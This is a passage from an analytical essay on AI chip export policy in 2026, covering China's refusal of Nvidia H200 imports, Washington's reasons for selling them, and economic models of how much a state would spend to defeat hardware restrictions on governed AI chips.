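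That month Beijing relented slightly and told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip wouldn't do, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). The total might be below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) notes that this was less than half of what the companies had requested. By August 19 ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong, the obvious place for them, doesn't have the electricity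 to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware).

In November two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The table compares them with what China can make, counting an H200 as one H100-equivalent and Huawei's best widely available chip, the 910C, as 0.8.

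| Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| H20s that Nvidia held or had ordered, July 2025 | about 140,000 |
| H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington approved | about 880,000 |
| Huawei's maximum output in 2025, as Kessler estimated it | about 160,000 |
| Huawei's planned output of 910Cs in 2026, as Bloomberg reported it | about 480,000 |
| All compute made in China, as ChinaTalk estimates it | 904,000 |

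So Beijing may have left more compute in Hong Kong than Huawei planned to produce with its 910C in all of 2026.

However, the 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would have cost $18 billion. Nvidia or its distributors might still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the two sources might have exaggerated. Even if the sources exaggerated, Washington approved about 880,000 chips and Nvidia sold perhaps a tenth of them, so China probably declined to buy several hundred thousand.

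Chinese companies wanted H200s. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier. That is around $107,000 per chip, when the same chips could have been brought in from Hong Kong for perhaps $30,000 each. Beijing is therefore partly responsible for the high black-market prices of late 2026. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

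### Why Beijing might refuse

On the normal-technology view, China could afford to refuse the chips. If each chip earns the $8,000 a year assumed earlier, going without 600,000 of them costs China $4.8 billion a year. The same chips would be worth nearly $400 billion to the distant follower in the worked example at a sharpness of 1, and about $30 billion at a sharpness of 4. A government that believed those figures and expected a decision soon would have let the chips in.

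The normal-technology view explains Beijing's refusals only if Beijing also wants to protect its own chipmakers. Otherwise, a government that sees chips as ordinary machinery should let companies buy whatever they can use profitably. If protection were the reason, Beijing would make exceptions where Chinese chips are weakest and withdraw them as those chips improve. It has done the first by approving H200s for training, where Chinese chips lag furthest behind. It wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips. Analysts quoted by Feng see the imports as a temporary way around the training bottleneck while domestic chipmakers catch up.

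Beijing may also have been bargaining. It turned down the H20, and five months later Washington offered the H200, which is more than six times as fast. But if bargaining were the main motive, import approvals should follow diplomatic deals, and Beijing should be holding out for something specific, such as Blackwell chips. Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold talks on AI, but in November Beijing was still blocking large imports of the H200.

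Fear of hidden functions does not seem to be Beijing's main reason for hesitating over Nvidia chips, though it is natural when a rival's legislators want location checks in exported chips. If it were the main reason, Beijing would keep the chips away from its most sensitive work and be at least as suspicious of smuggled ones, which nobody can return to the manufacturer for inspection. Instead, it approved H200s for training the country's best models, and its intelligence service reportedly helped smugglers. The concern probably matters more for armed forces and government offices than for companies like ByteDance. It would matter much more for governed chips, whose restrictions are openly known. A government that hesitates to import an ordinary H200 might refuse a governed one, and would then have no governed chip to attack.

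Fear of being cut off, by contrast, gives a government a reason to buy as many chips as possible while it still can. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign chipmaking equipment for this reason. Beijing may regard the chips in Hong Kong as a reserve it could bring in quickly during a crisis, but AI chips lose value too fast to make a good one. Refusing chips makes more sense if Beijing fears a slower kind of dependence, in which Chinese engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips and nobody fixes the problems with Huawei's.

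### Refusing chips in a long contest

A government could believe that winning the AI contest would bring a decisive advantage and still refuse the chips if it expected the contest to outlast them. An H200 bought in 2026 will be nearly useless by 2036, when a domestic chip industry might be at its strongest.

Suppose the contest might end either within the chips' working life or in ten years. In ten years the state will have 20 million H100-equivalents of its own making, and its rival will have 100 million. Suppose also that refusing imports now gives domestic chipmakers enough extra orders and experience to raise the state's total by 5%, to 21 million. At a sharpness of 1, that raises its chance of winning the later contest from 16.7% to 17.4%, which is worth $69 billion if the prize is $10 trillion. Importing 600,000 chips now does nothing for the later contest but is worth $397 billion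 if the contest ends soon. Refusing is then the better choice if

(chance of a late decision) × 69 > (chance of an early decision) × 397

This is true if the state puts the chance of an early decision below about 15%. If refusing raised later output by 20% instead of 5%, that cutoff would be about 40%.

The size of the prize does not affect this choice, because it multiplies both sides equally. The limit is 15% whether the prize is $1 trillion or $100 trillion. Beijing's refusal is therefore evidence about whether and when its leaders expect AI to become decisive, but almost none about how much they think is at stake.

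Refusing foreign chips helps domestic chipmakers only if they would otherwise lack customers, and in 2026 they probably had plenty. With H200s at three times the previous year's price, Huawei could presumably have sold every chip it made even if Beijing had let the whole stockpile in. In that case factories and equipment limited its output, and the import restrictions did little to raise it. The case for refusing then depends on the slower benefit of making engineers work with Chinese chips, which could be large but is hard to measure.

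The effects of imported chips can also outlast the chips. If leads in AI grow, as they do in many of the RAND simulations, early compute is worth more than late compute. A long contest therefore favours refusing imported chips only if leads in AI tend to fade, or if the lasting lead is in making chips.

### What the 25% is worth

Washington's 25% share of H200 sales seems like a price for the advantage that the chips give China. The share is $7,500 on a $30,000 chip, or between $6,250 and about $9,400 at the reported factory prices of smuggled chips, which range from $25,000 to $37,500. At $7,500 per chip, the government would have collected about $6.6 billion if all 879,868 approved chips had been sold, but at most $600 million on the latest quarter's $2.4 billion of sales.

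In the worked example, the leader loses whatever the follower gains, provided both value the prize at $10 trillion. The next table shows the leader's loss if the follower goes from 2 million H100-equivalents to 2.88 million.

| | Total | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at sharpness 1 | $569 billion | $647,000 |
| Loss at sharpness 4 | $52 billion | $59,000 |
| Government's 25% share | $6.6 billion | $7,500 |

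The share would cover the loss only if the prize were worth no more than about $1.3 trillion at a sharpness of 4, or $116 billion at a sharpness of 1. The second figure is very small for a contest that is supposed to decide the balance of power, since Nvidia took in that much revenue in a single quarter of 2026.

The United States gets more from each chip than the government's $7,500 tariff, though. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a $30,000 chip leaves roughly $22,000 for the company and the Treasury together. Washington may also expect trade concessions, or hope that Chinese developers will stay with American technology. A voluntary seller should value what it gives up at no more than everything it gets in return, and outsiders can measure only the tariff. The $7,500 would therefore be an upper limit on what the administration thinks the advantage is worth only if it got nothing else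 from the deal.

The way the share works also suggests that nobody calculated it from the strategic advantage given up. It is a percentage of the sale price, so it rises if Nvidia charges more and falls if Nvidia offers a discount, even though the chip does the same work. For the H20, a 15% share of roughly $12,000 would have been $1,800, or about $12,000 per H100-equivalent after adjusting for the chip's low speed. Washington therefore agreed to take less per unit of compute for the chip that is better for training. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the H20's memory makes it more useful for running models than its speed suggests, but a government selling strategic advantage would be unlikely to charge less for the more dangerous chip. The 25% share is legally a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The Constitution forbids taxes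 on exports, which is probably why the chips take this route.

### Why Washington sold

Several explanations fit some of the evidence, and each predicts something else that outsiders can check.

| Explanation | What else we should see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington sees AI as a normal technology | It allows newer chips as well | Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips stayed banned |
| It was bargaining with Beijing | Controls ease and tighten with trade talks | Trump eased them after a summit, but they tightened during a scandal |
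| It wanted to keep China dependent | It sells older chips in large numbers | It approved large numbers, but Beijing refused most of them |
| Nvidia lobbied successfully | Policy changes when Nvidia loses influence | It tightened within days of Jensen Huang's resignation |
| Different agencies want different things | Policies contradict each other at the same time | They did throughout 2026 |

Commerce approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to export. That share fits neither the belief that each chip could be decisive nor the belief that chips are ordinary computers. A government could take a middle position and sell older chips but not newer ones, but it would need a firm limit on quantity. The H200 is fast enough to be useful for training, and Mast thought that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's chips would probably let China overtake the United States. Approving 880,000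 chips would have increased the follower's compute in the example by 44%.

Lobbying explains the timing better. Huang had pressed the administration for months before it eased the controls. At $30,000 each, the 3.4 million chips in the applications would have brought Nvidia and AMD about $100 billion in revenue. Huang resigned in November over allegations that included an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. The government then tightened its rules, and Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on November 17, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping H200s to China. The scandal might have forced any administration to act, even if Huang had had little influence before it.

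The best-supported explanation is that officials in Washington disagreed. Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Roll Call (2026) reported in January that Mast's committee had voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict such exports. The White House AI adviser David Sacks opposed the bill and endorsed a post that said it would constrain Trump in dealing with China, according to ArcaMax. In April, while Commerce was still approving licences, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that chip controls had strengthened America's position in the "AI Arms Race". Mast's party controlled both the committee and the White House, so the disagreement wasn't simply partisan.

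The scrutiny also seems to have been light. Inquisitr reports that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application, although Nvidia's applications named two companies that Mast suspects of being fronts for smugglers. A government that firmly agreed compute was decisive would presumably have checked who the buyers were.

### The reversal of November 2026

On November 15 Commerce released a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the export controls by renting chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed Commerce to issue it. Agencies rarely say this in a press release, and the bureau had been approving H200 exports.

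According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. To prevent diversion, the rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents of compute abroad. If the rule eventually removed all of it, China would lose more compute than it would have gained from every H200 and AMD chip that Washington had approved.

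Legal sales limit what a state would spend on unlocking restricted chips, as smuggling does. While H200s are on sale for $30,000 plus a 25% tariff, a state has no reason to spend more than $37,500 per chip on unlocking H100s, or $3.75 billion for 100,000 of them. If legal sales end and smugglers charge $107,000 per chip, the limit rises to $10.7 billion. For Beijing, the limit should be much lower as long as there are unrestricted H200s in Hong Kong, because an official can bring them in by signing a permit.

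## The attacker budgets that chip-security designs assume

At the prices smugglers and legal sellers charged in 2026, a state that valued the compute highly enough could sensibly spend between $3.75 billion and $10.7 billion to unlock 100,000 H100s. The engineers who design restrictions for AI chips don't always specify an attacker's budget, and the budgets they do specify are smaller than this.

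In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each AI chip. Each block performs a minor but essential function and stops working unless it has recently received a valid licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

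Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a secret non-governmental project, with perhaps $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise, from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. Petrie treats a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession as a more ambitious case, and gives no budget for that state. It may have helped to design or manufacture the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

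Petrie offers the $1 billion as an example and doesn't explain it. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million, so a group that could buy chips would be wasting money by spending $1 billion. The figure makes more sense for a group that nobody will sell to and that badly wants to build something dangerous.

### Attackers without a price

Other designers sort attackers by motive and skill. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) introduced a scale of settings from minimally to covertly to openly adversarial, which O'Gara and colleagues later adopted. They also define protection as "tamper-proof" if no relevant attacker has the skill and budget to defeat it, and "tamper-resistant" if some attackers lack the budget but others don't. The same chip could therefore be tamper-proof while only companies want to unlock it and tamper-resistant once a state does. Applying these definitions requires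 knowing the attackers' budgets, which O'Gara and colleagues don't estimate.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) measures an attacker's resources in people instead of money. A company that cheats its regulator can probably involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might report it, although dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. A state that secretly cheats on a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and one that openly breaks the treaty might use thousands. Three thousand specialists at $250,000 a year each would cost $1.5 billion over two years, already more than Petrie's figure.

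Ansari sets a lower standard for security against states than against companies and well-funded non-state groups. For companies and non-state groups, breaking the restrictions should cost more than complying. Against states, the security only has to ensure that an attack leaves evidence inspectors can find later. Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the misuse of nuclear material but can't physically prevent it.

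The cost of complying depends on whether the owner can get a licence. For a company that wants to avoid paperwork, it is the price of the licence. An owner who would be refused one would have to give up the compute, and so lose everything it is worth. In that case, Ansari's standard amounts to the card industry's rule that an attack should cost more than it yields, but Ansari doesn't estimate the yield either.

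Evidence of tampering deters a state only if somebody is likely to find it and can act on it. In the earlier example of the normal-technology view, a supplier's price rise after an attack cost the state $12 billion. If inspectors have an even chance of discovering a $1 billion attack, its expected cost rises to $7 billion, which is more than the $6 billion that 200,000 extra chips are worth on that view. That expected cost would hardly matter to a state that values the same chips at $942 billion. If no outsider can visit the data centre, inspectors will never see the evidence. CNAS says evidence of tampering may be enough where inspectors can examine the chips from time to time, and suggests working towards stronger protection that reduces the need for inspections.

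*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie co-wrote, sets a higher standard, calling for devices that resist tampering even by states. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that current protections weren't designed to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Existing products are therefore poor evidence of whether anyone can build such devices.

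### RAND's five kinds of operation

Researchers who study AI model theft have been more specific about attackers' budgets. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attacks into five categories, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses the same categories for the theft of research ideas.

| Operation | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempt | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
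| Opportunistic professional | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| Criminal syndicate | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Petrie assumes a non-state group has a budget of $1 billion, the same amount RAND assigns to its most dangerous category, which covers only the few highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Petrie doesn't cite RAND's categories, so the two round numbers may match by coincidence.

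RAND drew up the categories in consultation with experts to give people who discuss security a common vocabulary. The budgets look like staffing estimates. If the largest operation lasts four years, its $1 billion budget comes to $250,000 a year for each of its 1,000 people. RAND didn't calculate the budgets from what a stolen model would be worth.

These budgets also understate what a state can do, because they cover a single operation and the state already has tools, laboratories and access built up over decades. RAND warns that one more attack costs such a state much less than the full cost of developing the capability. An attack that would cost a newcomer $1 billion might therefore cost an experienced intelligence service far less. The service might also have more to spend. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for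 training.

Stealing a model is easier than unlocking chips in one way and harder in another. A thief needs to succeed only once, because a stolen model can be copied for almost nothing, whereas unlocking one chip gives a state only that chip. But the thief has to get in and out unnoticed, while the owner of governed chips can work on them openly in its own laboratory and ruin some in the process. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, and notes that a company has a much harder time protecting a model from its own country's intelligence services. Governed chips abroad are similarly exposed to the state that hosts them from the day they arrive. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes buildings meant to withstand the most advanced states, but the operator of such a building is trying to keep the attacker out, whereas the operator of governed chips may be the attacker.

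### What $1 billion comes to per chip

None of these budgets is based on the value of the compute, so the next table compares the two by spreading $1 billion over three stocks of chips. The last two columns use the worked example, with a $10 trillion prize, a sharpness of 4 and a state that already has 2 million H100-equivalents. They assume that the rival doesn't respond.

| Chips unlocked | $1 billion, per chip | Cost of buying them at $30,000 each | Value if rival is five times larger | Value if rival is equal |
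|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $50 billion |
| 200,000 | $5,000 | $6 billion | $7.4 billion | $942 billion |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $30 billion | $64 billion | $3,350 billion |

At $30,000 per chip, a $1 billion attack costs more than three times as much as buying 10,000 chips, but a thirtieth as much as buying a million. The attack is cheaper than buying once the stock exceeds about 33,000 chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, which would raise that threshold to 40,000. At the $150,000 per H100-equivalent that resellers in China were asking in late 2026, the threshold falls to about 6,700, so even Petrie's 10,000 chips might be worth unlocking.

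A design that survives a $1 billion attack costs more than $1 billion to break, but the test doesn't show how much more. If the true cost is $1.2 billion, a state with 200,000 governed chips should pay for the attack under any of the beliefs in the table, unless it has a cheaper way to get the compute. If the true cost is $10 billion, only the state with an equal rival should pay, and only if it can't buy the chips for $6 billion.

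A fixed attacker budget also becomes an easier test for a security design as a state's stock of chips grows, because it leaves less money to attack each chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If a state's stock of governed chips grew that fast, 10,000 H100-equivalents would become about 280,000 in four years, and a $1 billion budget would go from $100,000 per H100-equivalent to about $3,600.

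### One break for every chip, or one break per chip

An attacker's total budget matters less than how the cost of an attack rises with the number of chips. Finding a flaw shared by every chip of a given design may be very expensive, but exploiting it on each additional chip costs almost nothing. Attackers have to defeat other protections separately on each chip, so the total cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

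Suppose three designs each cost an attacker about $1 billion to defeat on 10,000 chips. The first has a common flaw that costs $1 billion to find. The second also has a common flaw that costs $1 billion to find, but each chip then costs another $5,000 to unlock, as in the example at the start. The third has no common flaw, and each chip costs $100,000 to unlock.

| Chips | Common flaw | Common flaw plus $5,000 per chip | $100,000 per chip |
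|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1 billion | $1.05 billion | $1 billion |
| 200,000 | $1 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| 1 million | $1 billion | $6 billion | $100 billion |

A designer who tested all three against a $1 billion attack on 10,000 chips would rate them about equally secure. But a state with a million chips would have to spend a hundred times as much to defeat the third as to defeat the first.

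Work on each chip also takes time and equipment. If one machine needs a day per chip, 100 machines can process 10,000 chips in a little over three months, but would need 27 years to process a million. An attacker who ruins one chip in five also loses $7,500 worth of hardware for every chip unlocked.

An attacker usually has to succeed only once against a computer system, but Petrie's design puts thousands of blocks on each chip so that the attacker has to succeed repeatedly. If all the blocks were identical, a single mistake in their logic could let an attacker defeat them all, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip and using different licensing keys for different batches. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for the protections that smartcard makers have found necessary.

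Ansari considers it economically implausible for even very capable states to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a state compromising a whole production run by tampering with the design or the factory. That worry seems right, but whether altering chips individually is implausible depends on how much the state believes they are worth. Spending $20 billion to unlock 200,000 chips makes no economic sense for a state that values them at $6 billion, but it would be a bargain for one that values them at $942 billion. The second state might still not have enough machines and specialists to do it.

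### Why designers use a budget anyway

An engineer can't test a chip against an attacker with an unlimited budget. A budget of $1 billion gives a testing team a definite attacker to imitate, much as a crash test uses a fixed speed although real drivers don't. RAND calls its framework for protecting research ideas "conditional rather than prescriptive" because it describes the protection an organisation probably needs against a given attacker and leaves the choice of attacker to the organisation. Read the same way, Petrie's $1 billion is a test assumption rather than a forecast of what anyone will spend, and a chip that passes the test may not be safe from every state.

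Designers also argue that protection doesn't have to be perfect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says it is enough if breaking the restrictions costs more than it gains "for most actors in most circumstances". It cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which it says raised the cost of secret violations through impromptu inspections. The precedent is awkward because the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the exceptions included the state it most needed to restrain. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme.

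The case for delay is stronger, because chips lose value quickly. At the $8,000 a year assumed earlier, an 18-month attack uses up $12,000 of the $32,000 that a chip would earn over four years, before discounting. Manufacturers can also change the protections in each new generation, forcing the attacker to pay for a new method each time. CNAS proposes introducing the restrictions in stages, starting with simple software licences on chips bound for countries where smuggling is likely, and relying on the restrictions in more hostile places only after testing. It also suggests a public prize for finding flaws in today's chips. If an amateur won it, designers would learn cheaply that an attack costs far less than $1 billion. They would learn much less if nobody won, since a state that found a flaw would keep it secret.

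Imperfect protection can also limit the scale of an attack. Leading developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s, so a state that could unlock only 10,000 would be far from matching them. But 10,000 well-connected H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days. According to Kaplan, that is more than Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 Claude models.

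## Whether a state's attack budget has an upper limit

In most of the earlier examples, an attack on governed chips was certain to work. In practice it might fail, and a state whose attack failed could often still buy, rent or make the compute it wanted. Both facts lower what a state should spend on an attack. Two states that are equally desperate to win the AI contest can therefore have very different attack budgets, one modest and one enormous, depending on their odds of success and their other ways of getting compute.

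### Deriving the limit

A state should pay up to W, the value of the unlocked compute, to unlock its chips if it cannot get the compute any other way, the attempt is sure to work, and nobody will punish it.

Now suppose the state could also buy or rent the same amount of compute for S. This substitute would arrive later than the unlocked compute, making it worth L less. Using it would leave the state with W − S − L, whereas a successful attack would give it W before the cost of the attack. The difference is S + L, so the state should spend no more than that on the attack. If S + L is more than W, the substitute isn't worth using and the limit is W again. The limit is therefore min(W, S + L).

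The attack succeeds only with some chance q. If the state can still use the substitute after a failure, failing costs it only the money it spent, so the attack is worth q × min(W, S + L) on average. Finally, the state may be caught and punished. Let D be the expected cost of that, meaning the cost multiplied by the chance that it happens. Then

attack budget ≤ q × min(W, S + L) − D

Comparing the state's two options directly gives the same answer. An attack that costs A leaves the state with q × W + (1 − q) × (W − S − L) − A − D on average. This exceeds W − S − L when A is less than q × (S + L) − D.

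The restrictions deter the state if breaking them costs more than this limit. A state with a negative limit shouldn't attack even if attacking is free.

The table applies the formula to the 200,000 extra chips in the worked example, with D set to zero in every row. In the last three rows, the state's rival is five times larger, the prize is $10 trillion and the contest sharpness is 1, which makes the chips worth $137 billion. The $10 billion substitute is what 200,000 smuggled H100s would cost at $50,000 each.

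| Situation | W | S + L | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.5 | Limit at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | $6 billion | At least $6 billion | $0.6 billion | $3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Race, substitute available at once | $137 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | $9 billion |
| Race, delay costs $40 billion | $137 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion | $45 billion |
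| Race, no timely substitute | $137 billion | None | $14 billion | $68 billion | $123 billion |

These figures are illustrative. The least certain input is q, because nobody has attacked a finished version of most of the proposed designs. D could also be large. In the normal-technology example, a supplier discovered an attack and raised its prices, which cost the state $12 billion. If the state has an even chance of being caught, D is $6 billion. At q = 0.5, subtracting D eliminates the budget in the first two rows but lowers the others only to $19 billion and $62 billion.

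The formula also assumes that the substitute remains available after a failed attack. In the third row, a state that waits for the substitute gains a net $87 billion or so. If a failed attack made every supplier stop selling to the state, an even chance of failure would mean an expected loss of about $43 billion of that gain. That is more than the $25 billion the attack is worth, so the state should leave the chips alone. A supplier who can credibly threaten to stop selling may therefore deter an attack even when the chip's own protections would not.

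### Why the cost of waiting matters most

Suppose a race narrative convinces the follower that the prize is worth $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Its extra chips are now worth almost $1.4 trillion to it. But if it can immediately buy equivalent chips for $10 billion, the limit on its attack budget at even odds is still $5 billion, because valuing the compute more doesn't raise the price of the substitute.

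With a delay, the larger prize raises the limit a great deal. The $40 billion in the third row is roughly what a 14-month wait would cost if the chips' $137 billion value were spread evenly over four years. If the prize is ten times larger, the same wait costs $400 billion, and the limit rises from $25 billion to $205 billion. On the normal-technology view, 14 months without 200,000 chips costs about $1.9 billion in lost earnings.

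A belief in a sharper contest has the opposite effect on this follower. At a sharpness of 4, the chips are worth only $7.4 billion to it, which is less than the substitute costs, so its limit is $3.7 billion however long the substitute takes. A state that is level with its rival values the chips at $942 billion. Its limit is $5 billion if the substitute is available immediately, but about $142 billion if it has to wait 14 months.

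A state that values a chip at $685,000 and can buy one for $50,000 should both buy chips and unlock them. After buying 200,000 chips, the follower at a sharpness of 1 would still value the next 200,000 at about $132 billion. S must therefore be the cost of the next chips the state could get after using up the cheaper ones, and the $5 billion limit holds only if sellers can supply another 200,000 at the same price.

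Smugglers may be able to supply the chips only slowly. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they brought about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. At that pace, another 200,000 would take five months. That wait would cost the follower about $14 billion and raise its limit from $5 billion to $12 billion. Unless it is permanent, a chip shortage therefore has much the same effect as a delay.

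### What happens when other routes close

Success in either export enforcement or chip security makes the other harder. If the follower can legally buy H200s for $37,500 each, including the tariff, 200,000 cost $7.5 billion, and the upper limit on its budget for an attack with even odds of success is $3.75 billion. At the late-2026 smuggling price of about $150,000 per H100-equivalent, the limit is $15 billion. If nobody will sell to the follower, the limit is $68 billion.

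Closing one route into China has already made the chips inside the country more valuable. James (2026) reported in June, in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, that servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze. Some buyers were converting gaming chips for AI. The same shortage would presumably have made a governed chip already in the country more tempting to unlock.

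The American remote-access rule of November 2026 restricts chip rental more tightly than its word "significant" suggests. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre needs a licence if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or only about 760 H100s. Total processing performance is the measure that American export rules use for chips. Linked data centres count together, so renting 200,000 H100-equivalents below the threshold would take more than 260 unlinked sites. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

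Closing a route doesn't always remove its chips from the market. Smugglers could buy some of the thousands of B300s that sellers offered after the rule, which would make smuggled chips cheaper as remote rental disappeared. Stan quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that the new rules "close off indirect access" through both smuggling and remote rental, and reports that Nvidia has stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. If both routes close, buyers will have less room to switch from one to the other.

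Better enforcement also leaves the state with less compute, which changes W. Suppose the follower loses half of its 2 million H100-equivalents.

| Belief of the follower | Value of 200,000 extra chips before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | $5.9 billion | $8.1 billion |
| $10 trillion prize, sharpness 1 | $137 billion | $162 billion |
| $10 trillion prize, sharpness 4 | $7.4 billion | $1.1 billion |

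In the last row, enforcement pushes the follower so far behind that attacking governed chips hardly seems worthwhile. In the other two rows, enforcement makes each remaining chip more valuable. A government that tightens export controls therefore can't tell whether it has made an attack more or less likely unless it knows how its rival thinks the contest works.

This doesn't mean governments should leave smuggling routes open to protect chip restrictions, because a state that buys smuggled chips gets the compute the restrictions were meant to deny it without having to attack anything. But if the aim is to control how chips are used rather than who has them, the designer can offer a licence as a better substitute for breaking the restrictions. An owner who can get full use of a chip by accepting inspections has no reason to spend more on breaking the restrictions than the inspections would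 cost. The licence is no substitute if the owner wants the chip for work that no inspector would approve.

### When ordinary uses justify a large attack

Some chip designers assume that an attacker has a budget of $1 billion. A state could justify spending more than that without believing it is in a race. If a chip is worth $30,000 and an attack has an even chance of success, an attempt to unlock about 67,000 chips has an expected value of $1 billion. At a one-in-ten chance, the attempt would need to cover about 333,000 chips to have the same expected value.

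Stocks of that size are realistic. Suppose the 880,000 or so chips that the US government approved for export to China had been governed chips, each equal to an H100 and useless without a licence, and that China already had the 2 million chips in the worked example. If benefits grow as the square root of the number of chips, unlocking the governed chips would be worth $24 billion on the normal-technology view. If an attack had an even chance of success, and the state had no cheaper alternative and faced no penalty, it could sensibly spend up to $12 billion on the attack.

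D is the main restraint on such a state, because the state expects to keep buying from its supplier. That restraint weakens as the stock of chips grows, because a penalty larger than the value of 10,000 chips may be smaller than the value of 880,000.

### What money can't buy

The formula gives the highest price worth paying for an attack with a particular chance of success, but it doesn't show that a state can usefully spend that much. If success is worth $50 billion, each additional $1 billion has to raise the chance of success by at least two percentage points to be worth spending.

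Suppose spending A billion dollars on an attack gives it an A / (A + 10) chance of success, so $10 billion gives a 50% chance and $30 billion gives a 75% chance. A state that would gain only $10 billion from success shouldn't attack at all. If it would gain $50 billion, it should spend about $12 billion, and if it would gain $942 billion, it should spend about $87 billion. Between those last two cases, the gain grows about 19 times larger but the best budget grows only about seven times larger, because each extra billion adds less to the chance of success.

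The scarcity of specialists is one reason for such diminishing returns. Spending $25 billion on salaries over two years, at $250,000 per person per year, would mean hiring 50,000 people, while the largest operation in RAND's categories has 1,000. A state can pay existing experts more, but training new ones takes years. The relevant experts may also be needed for other work. CSIS says that replacing American chip-design software requires decades of industrial know-how, which Chinese companies have to develop almost from scratch. Moving chip engineers to an attack on foreign chips leaves less expertise for making Chinese ones, even though making them is an alternative to the attack.

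Equipment limits the number of chips a state can unlock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that an attack on the hardware scales only if enough attempts succeed, the equipment is available, and attacking each chip takes little enough time and money. Exploiting a flaw shared by every chip would avoid most of these obstacles.

Money doesn't guarantee delivery, even of a chip that is openly for sale. The business magazine Caijing (财经杂志) found sellers in the B300 trade who broke contracts because prices were rising so fast. A seller who had agreed to deliver a server for 7 million yuan could resell it for 13 million when it arrived, pay a 30% penalty and still be more than 3 million yuan better off. The buyer got a refund and compensation, but no server. Authorities also seize goods in transit. In August, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, announced charges against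 nine people over exports of high-end servers.

A refund with a 30% penalty might be adequate for an ordinary buyer, but the penalty does little to make up for lost months, which are the main loss for a state that thinks the contest will soon be over. Unreliable smugglers therefore raise L, which makes an attack on chips already in the state's possession more attractive.

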